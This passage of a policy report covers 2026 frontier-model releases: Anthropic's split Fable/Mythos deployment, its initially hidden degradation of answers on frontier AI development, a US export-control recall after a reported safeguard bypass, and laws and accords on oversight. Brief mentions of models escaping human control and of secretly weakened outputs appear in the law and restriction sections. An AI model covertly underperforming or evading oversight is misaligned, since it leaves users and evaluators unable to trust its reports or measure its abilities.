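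In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing defenders by the harm an attack on them could cause is sensible, but it excludes most people who would want the model for AI research.

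### One model in two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model under two names. The public could buy Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two have the same weights. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports, and again in November with version 5.2.

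The main difference is in the classifiers. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the app tells the user which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default, with a category for the reason, but they can choose to have the weaker model answer instead.

No classifier can perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that someone who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Overall, Anthropic said a classifier intervened in under 5% of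 sessions.

The weaker the replacement model, the more a user loses when a task is blocked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives November scores for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, which would be the replacement if Anthropic still uses its latest Opus model. Fable leads by 49.1% to 45.5% on FrontierCode, a test of difficult programming, and by 74.6% to 58.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents. Judging by these scores, a user loses much more performance when a research task is blocked than when a coding task is.

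### The restriction on AI research

Fable 5 had another restriction, which Anthropic disclosed in the system card but not in its launch announcement. It applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were building pre-training systems, spreading training across many chips and designing AI chips. Anthropic expected the vast majority of AI research to be unaffected.

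*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which linked the restriction to recent models' ability to accelerate their own development. Anthropic did not want to speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Its ban on using Claude to build competing models would not stop developers willing to break it.

Anthropic imposed the restriction even though the same system card placed Mythos 5 below the company's threshold for automated research. A forecaster therefore can't assume that developers will impose such restrictions only after a model reaches a threshold.

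At first, users could not see the restriction. Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic weakened its answers through methods such as modifying the user's request and steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, the disclosure was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and developers found it within hours.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected objections to the limits. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities slows science,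 such as AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. The frontier would therefore still advance and power would become more concentrated, a problem that disclosure alone could not solve.

Anthropic apologised within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Goldman. The company's revised system card of 11 June describes a visible switch to an Opus model when a classifier detects frontier AI development. Anthropic kept the restriction and warned that the classifiers might block more harmless requests while it refined them.

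Making the switch visible let people studying the model tell whether it was bad at a task or the lab had interfered. When a lab secretly weakens answers, outside tests will understate what the model can do.

Howard's objection is harder to answer. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, so the restriction probably slows them very little. It would do more to slow a developer that can afford to train a large model but has no equally good assistant, and Anthropic's safety argument is strongest if that developer is also careless. For academics who study how models are trained, the restriction is mostly a drawback. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on LessWrong, describes it as legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from building frontier models with Claude, and suggests that its motives are a mixture of competition and safety. Both motives would get stronger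 as models get better at research.

### How much work it blocked

Anthropic estimated that the original restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. This figure is a poor measure of the effect on AI researchers, because most customers never try to build a frontier model. If 0.1% of requests came from people who do, and the restriction affected only them, it would interfere with 30% of their requests.

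Reports of wrongly blocked work come mostly from individuals. Besides the complaints about document reviews and cybersecurity safeguards described earlier, a commenter on *Model access for third-parties* was blocked after asking Fable about an article's claim that the human brain is undertrained. The commenter could see the block but not its cause, and first suspected that Fable blocked anything related to recursive self-improvement, then thought the biology classifier might be responsible.

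Two replies from people at evaluation organisations matter more, because their work depends on access. One wrote that Apollo Research had no access to Fable without the strict classifiers for AI research. Another, who develops evaluation methods at METR, wrote that always having to work under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well models do AI research. METR had not disclosed what access it had to Fable, but OpenAI had let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without the model's safeguards before release.

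These comments from mid-2026 show that Anthropic had not automatically exempted every organisation that checks AI models for danger, but they don't show how often Fable blocked legitimate research. The employee-like access Anthropic gave METR staff in October may have solved the problem for them, but not for other outsiders.

### What applies to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has not clearly stated whether the restriction on frontier AI development still applies to Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable's safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the two versions differ only in their safeguards, "primarily in biology and cybersecurity".

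This doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the restriction. The June announcement didn't mention it either, although it was in force at the time. A list of differences between Fable and Mythos would also leave out a restriction that applied equally to both. And Anthropic's reason for the restriction has become stronger, because the company told the US securities regulator in November that it had met its threshold for automated research.

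The restriction therefore probably still exists, though Anthropic may have narrowed it. A developer could check by sending Fable 5.2 ordinary requests about large-scale training and seeing whether any return a refusal in that category.

### Who can apply for fewer restrictions

Anthropic has formal vetting programmes for cybersecurity and biology but lists none for AI research.

| Field | Programme in November 2026 | Who can apply | What approved users get |
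|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cyber Verification Program | Security teams | Advanced cybersecurity abilities in Mythos 5.2 and several other Claude models |
| Biology | Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers | Advanced biology abilities in Mythos 5.2 |
| AI research | None listed | Nobody, through a public programme | Whatever the lab agrees with individual evaluators |

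Approval in one field does not imply approval in another. In June, Anthropic planned a biology programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved researchers but keep the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic does not promise help with frontier AI development in its descriptions of either programme.

A vetting programme is easier to design for security work than for AI research. A security team can show which software it protects, and everyone who uses that software benefits when the team fixes a flaw. An AI researcher with good intentions may still speed up AI development in general, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid. The lab would therefore have to judge what the research was for and who might use the results, as well as check the researcher's identity and motives.

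A small programme for safety researchers and evaluators would still be possible. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* argued that a lab could keep the added risk small by giving special access to far fewer outsiders than employees, say a fifth as many. The comment was mainly about letting outsiders fine-tune models, but the argument applies here too. The programme would need to specify whether researchers could only study the model or also use it to speed up their own work. For example, an evaluator might be allowed to test a model for danger but not to run thousands of copies on a research project.

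### Deciding whether a model counts as released

For a model like Fable 5, a judge should record separately whether the product is publicly available and whether the public can use it to automate research.

A model is public as a product if almost anyone can buy access to it. *Model access for third-parties* suggests testing this by asking whether PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, could use the model. No lab would pick that group as a favoured partner, so if it can buy access, most others can too. A private deal with a drug company would not count as public access. The public version must also have the same weights as the model in question. If a lab sells only a smaller model distilled from its best one, the best one is still unreleased.

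A model is public as a researcher if buyers can also use it for the work that the lab's own staff do with it when they build the next model. To test this, a judge could collect a range of such tasks, from fixing training code to designing a pre-training run, and submit them to the public version. The judge should weight each task by how long a person would need to do it without AI. If the full model speeds up work by a factor $s$, the weaker one by a factor $w$, and classifiers send a share $b$ of the work to the weaker one, the public user's total speedup is

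$$\frac{1}{\frac{1-b}{s}+\frac{b}{w}}.$$

Suppose the full model makes research 10 times faster and the weaker one makes it 3 times faster. If classifiers block the full model from doing a fifth of the work and the weaker model does that part instead, the user's speedup falls from 10 to about 6.8, a loss of almost a third. A judge who requires the public to keep at least 80% of the full speedup would let the lab block about 11% of the work. The 80% cut-off is a convention, so the judge should set it before seeing the results.

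Some research restrictions could be hidden, as Fable 5's was at first, so comparing the quality of the public version's answers with an unrestricted version's is safer than counting refusals. Mythos may not be a suitable comparison, because it could be subject to the same restriction on AI development. An embedded evaluator with access to the lab's internal version could make a better comparison.

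A model that has been released may also be unavailable on a given date. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, but Anthropic suspended it three days later after a US export order and restored it on 1 July. It had therefore been released by 30 June, but the public could not use it that day.

| Model | Public as a product? | Public as a researcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No, only for chosen organisations | No |
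| The model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes, as Fable 5 | Partly: available for most AI research, blocked for frontier development |
| The model behind Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Yes, as Fable 5.2 | Unconfirmed, and probably partly |
| Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, as of August 2026 | No | No |

If a forecasting question is only about whether the public will get a model, Fable 5 should count as released. Whether a lab has given up its research advantage depends on what researchers can do with the model, and by that standard Anthropic kept part of its advantage when it released Fable 5.

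## How the US government held back, recalled and cleared models in 2026

The Trump administration began 2026 with a hands-off policy on AI, but by July it had intervened in the release of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. In late April it objected when Anthropic wanted to give Mythos Preview to more organisations. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 in stages. Only the June action against Anthropic involved a legal order.

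### The objection to sharing Mythos more widely

About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more. The White House opposed this for two reasons, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared misuse, especially after a small group of unauthorised users got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They also doubted that Anthropic could serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own use of Mythos. The National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, was already using it.

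The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials, including the AI adviser David Sacks, thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking to the government about bringing in more partners, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

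According to these reports, officials objected without issuing a legal order. In early June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, roughly twice as many as it had wanted to add in April. It is unclear whether or why the officials changed their minds. The dispute delayed new partners by about five weeks at most.

### The June directive

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it now needed a licence before it could give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

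The order did not bar American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company shut off both models for everyone. Checking its own subscribers would not have been enough, because many people use a model through another company's software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that customers' internal tools and automated agents can also pass requests from foreign employees to the model.

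The shutdown took a few hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21pm Washington time. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and stopped getting answers at 9:59pm.

The immediate cause was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed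 a letter supporting the company.

Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI czar, defended the order as a last resort. In his account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the bypass was serious enough to help someone operate a cyberweapon. But Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic also writes that government testers agreed that both its original and its improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, officials had little technical reason for a worldwide recall, though they may not have known this on 12 June.

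A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch and received approval to deploy it, iTnews reports. This testing did not prevent the model's recall three days after launch.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on export control law, which the Commerce Department normally uses to restrict sales of goods such as advanced chips. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

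An export rule could cover people inside the United States because when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The deemed export rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two main doubts about the order. First, the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals. Second, customers never receive the model. They send a request and get an answer, while the weights stay on servers Anthropic controls. The Commerce Department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

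Under the rules on ordinary software, giving a foreign national the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This weakens one reply the government could make, that distillation gives customers part of the technology.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify controls on dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters didn't work. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, leaving the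 legal question open.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The government's case was stronger for them because some work directly with model weights, which Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both consider the clearest example of controlled technology. Export law may therefore give the government stronger authority over part of a lab's internal deployment than over its sales to the public.

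That hold was incomplete, because the order did not stop American citizens and permanent residents at Anthropic from using the models, but it could still disrupt research. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem and, if it lasted, make it very hard for American labs to recruit abroad. The disruption would be worse at a lab that relied on a model to automate research, because its foreign researchers could suddenly lose their most useful tool.

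### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed mostly out of the talks, which reduced friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

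The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. This order makes sense if officials were more worried about who used the model than about what it could do. It meant Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to the underlying model several days before the public did.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

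As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and basic biology since its first release, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic also promised designated officials early access to any model that significantly advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They would be able to test the model's safeguards too, with help from Anthropic's staff and some of its computing power. Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass is. The draft scale is based on how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. By Anthropic's account,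 the June bypass would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have shortened the dispute, since much of it was about whether the bypass was serious.

### OpenAI's staged launch of GPT-5.6

Officials already wanted to see models before release when the Fable dispute began. In early May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

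OpenAI spent about a month showing GPT-5.6 to the government before the model's limited launch, and Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology then asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

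On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but objected to "the government picking the customers", Fatimah reports in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

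Formally, the government requested the limited preview rather than ordering it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company agreed to the request but didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". When a source said the administration had approved the public launch, a White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The official pointed out that Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing of AI models.

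But OpenAI was deciding whether to agree just after the government had forced its main competitor's best models off the market, and it could reasonably have expected trouble if it refused. It also had a practical reason to cooperate, because it thought a short preview was the fastest way to get the model to everyone. The public waited 13 days longer than the first partners, which is a small disruption compared with a recall.

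### Later releases

Staged launches continued, but the government's role in them is less clear. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the government's approval for the lists of partners that could use their strongest cybersecurity models. In The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, an official denies that the government approves releases.

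In August the White House met the labs about a voluntary review process for advanced models but did not plan to publish the details, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that the process covers only closed models. It therefore excludes open-weight releases, the only kind that a government cannot reverse.

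OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra in stages, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the delay to OpenAI's decision to do more safety testing. Officials may still have reviewed Astra under the unpublished process. Anthropic had promised early access, so officials probably previewed Fable 5.1 and 5.2 too, though nothing suggests that they limited either launch as they did GPT-5.6's.

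Testing by other governments may have become less common. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that by late September the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model.

### Pressure through contracts

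As a customer, the government can also affect a lab's decisions. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After contract talks broke down, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually applies to foreign adversaries. Military contractors can't use Anthropic's models in their work for the Pentagon (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Reuters).

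The designation puts pressure on labs to agree with the government, because they can lose business from the Pentagon and its contractors, but it does not stop Anthropic from releasing anything. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement law, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives the agency negotiating the contract a huge amount of power, and that the contract's terms can become the administration's policy in practice.

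The government's need for the models limited this pressure and gave their developers some leverage. In April, some officials were negotiating to use Mythos Preview across the federal government while others tried to blacklist its developer, Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The White House also considered an executive action that would let agencies work around the designation.

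A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in September by two votes to one. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Every lab that sells access to a closed model has that ability, so the reasoning could apply to Anthropic's competitors too. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

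The administration's methods differed in legal force, but none kept a model from its intended users for long.

| Method | Example | Legal force | Delay to wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal objection | Mythos Preview's expansion | None reported | About five weeks at most |
| Request before launch | GPT-5.6 | None | 13 days after the limited launch |
| Export control order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | 19 days for Fable 5 |
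| Negotiated clearance | Lutnick's letters of 26 and 30 June | Commerce could reimpose controls | Ended the delay, with conditions for future models |
| Pressure through contracts | Anthropic's supply-chain designation | Restricts military contractors | None directly |

The administration treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, which led some people to suspect a political motive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by citing the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. But Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the bypass. OpenAI also agreed to wait, while Anthropic, by the officials' account, had refused to act. The comparison therefore can't show whether the administration was hostile to Anthropic or would have treated any lab that refused as harshly.

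### Secrecy and speed

Critics objected to the secrecy of these decisions as well as their substance. The government did not publish Lutnick's letter of 12 June, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg obtained a copy. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that Commerce could have ended speculation by explaining the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models might face the same treatment. The administration also did not reveal how it chose the organisations that could use Mythos 5. Investors wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Mark Pincus, an investor in both labs, said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target".

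The main defence is that the government had to act quickly. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials thought foreigners could unlock dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious choice was to stop access first and examine the evidence later. Just Security, despite its criticism, accepts that Commerce may have had no alternative to one-off private orders unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules.

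This is a reasonable defence of a temporary stop. Officials also had good reason to keep the details of the bypass secret, since attackers could have used them. But the defence does not explain why officials went the next 18 days without publishing criteria for restoring access. It is even less convincing for the August review process, which they had two months to prepare. They might want to keep the test questions secret so that labs can't train models to answer them, but they could still publish what happens to a model that fails.

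The administration was also partly responsible for the lack of a better tool. In May 2025 it rescinded a rule that would have created an export control category for model weights, and its June 2026 executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a transparent process set out in law, so its disagreement with the administration was partly over procedure.

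### What this means for research-automating models

In all three cases, the administration was worried about cyberattacks, not about AI speeding up AI research. The June executive order likewise directed officials to decide which models needed attention by assessing their cyber capabilities. A model that was much better at research but no better at hacking might therefore attract little attention.

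In practice, skill at research and skill at hacking tend to come together. Mythos Preview's hacking ability, for example, came from its general skill with code. A strong research model will probably concern officials for its hacking ability alone, but they may be satisfied once its developer has limited the hacking. The government let Fable 5 return after Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier, and the restriction on frontier AI development was Anthropic's own idea.

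Officials also review internal use less closely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to compare versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A lab that wants to avoid a dispute with officials therefore has one more reason to keep its best research model for internal use. If it does, the government could still restrict foreign employees' access, as it did in June.

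Officials could start treating research ability as a security problem. One law Lutnick cited allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and a model that could help a Chinese lab catch up might qualify. Such a dispute would be harder to settle than the one over Fable 5. Anthropic could train a classifier to block one reported technique in about two weeks, but research ability is much of what makes the model valuable. The developer might have to block AI research for most customers or sell only to people whose identity and work it had checked.

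## Laws, agreements and bills that bear on release

Officials handled Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 case by case, but a lab that wants to release a strong model, or keep one to itself, also faces standing rules. How much a rule matters depends on what triggers it, whether it covers models that only the lab's staff use, whether it lets anyone stop a release, and what the penalty is for breaking it.

### California and New York

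California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These duties start with training, so a lab can't avoid them by never selling the model. But the computing threshold can miss capable models, because better algorithms let a lab train an equally capable model with less computing.

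California requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every quarter, they must also send a summary of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the public (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). They must report serious safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If they release a new model, they must also publish a report on it.

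California's SB 53 gives no one the power to stop a release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack largely on its own, or escaping human control. Faster AI research doesn't count by itself, so a lab could double its rate of progress and still truthfully report that its internal use of models posed little catastrophic risk.

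New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Charnock and colleagues list the act among the laws that require developers to report privately to regulators on internal AI use.

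Charnock and colleagues complain that SB 53 doesn't specify what those reports must contain. They propose that labs disclose how their internal models relate to the ones they sell, what share of internal computing goes to each, and how long the models work without human direction. Labs would also report the models' scores on tests of AI research after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Regulators could then estimate the access gap without putting evaluators inside the lab. The public would learn less, because the proposal lets labs publish only summaries of sensitive information.

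### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold than California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the provider must assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. The code lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among its sources of systemic risk, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026).

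The EU's penalties are also much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. The Commission can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing.

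It is an open question whether any of this applies to a model that a lab uses only internally, and Pistillo sets out the arguments on each side. The Act covers providers that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. It also covers organisations in the Union that use AI systems, and foreign providers whose systems produce output that people use there. An American lab with engineers in Dublin could fall under the first two provisions. If its internal model writes code for products sold in Europe, the third might also apply.

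These provisions concern AI systems, meaning a model plus the software around it. The duties on systemic risk apply to models, and they depend on whether the provider has placed the model on the market. A recital (an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret a law) excludes a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are unaffected. A lab would struggle to argue that a model that builds its next commercial model is not essential to its products. But it could reply that customers buy the successor, which will have to meet the rules itself.

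Labs can also point to two exemptions. One covers systems and models that a provider develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A model that also drafts contracts or writes product code would probably not qualify. The other covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Read literally, it could exempt a model indefinitely as long as the lab never sold it. Pistillo thinks one can reconcile the exemptions with the provisions on scope by reading each in light of the Act's definitions, which would narrow the exemptions.

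The code has a similar gap. Its signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models, but they report this when they are about to place the model on the market. The office may therefore learn how a lab used its best research model only if the lab decides to sell it.

### The 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, according to Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call. The administration has not made public some details, including which models the reviews cover and what the thresholds are (Fortune, 2026). Democrats in Congress were still pressing for these details in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

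The order's reviews take place before release and mostly don't cover internal use. Officials can't use the order to block a model, and a lab faces no penalty for declining a review. Testing under the Commerce Department's agreements with the labs also takes place before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

The reviews get any force they have from other laws. The Commerce Department used export controls to shut down Fable 5 in June, and it could try to do the same to a model from a lab that refuses a review.

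### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Later White House statements name SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

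The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
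4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The first layer applies during training, so the accord covers even models that a company never releases. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The text allows that Congress or regulators may later turn the four layers into law. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission might charge a company that broke its promise with deceiving the public, though it would be difficult to prove that customers relied on the accord.

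The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed on with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

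Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The four layers also do not require a company to wait for an auditor's verdict before it launches a model or starts using one internally. Each company also appears to set its own minimum standards. An auditor can usefully establish whether a lab follows the standards it wrote, but may have little to say about whether they are strict enough.

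The accord will probably require the least change at Anthropic and OpenAI, because it accepts evaluators as well as auditors and both companies already work with outside evaluators. It could make more difference at Meta and SpaceX, whose AI work has had less outside scrutiny.

### The Senate bill blocked on the same day

A few hours before the White House released the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The bill was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

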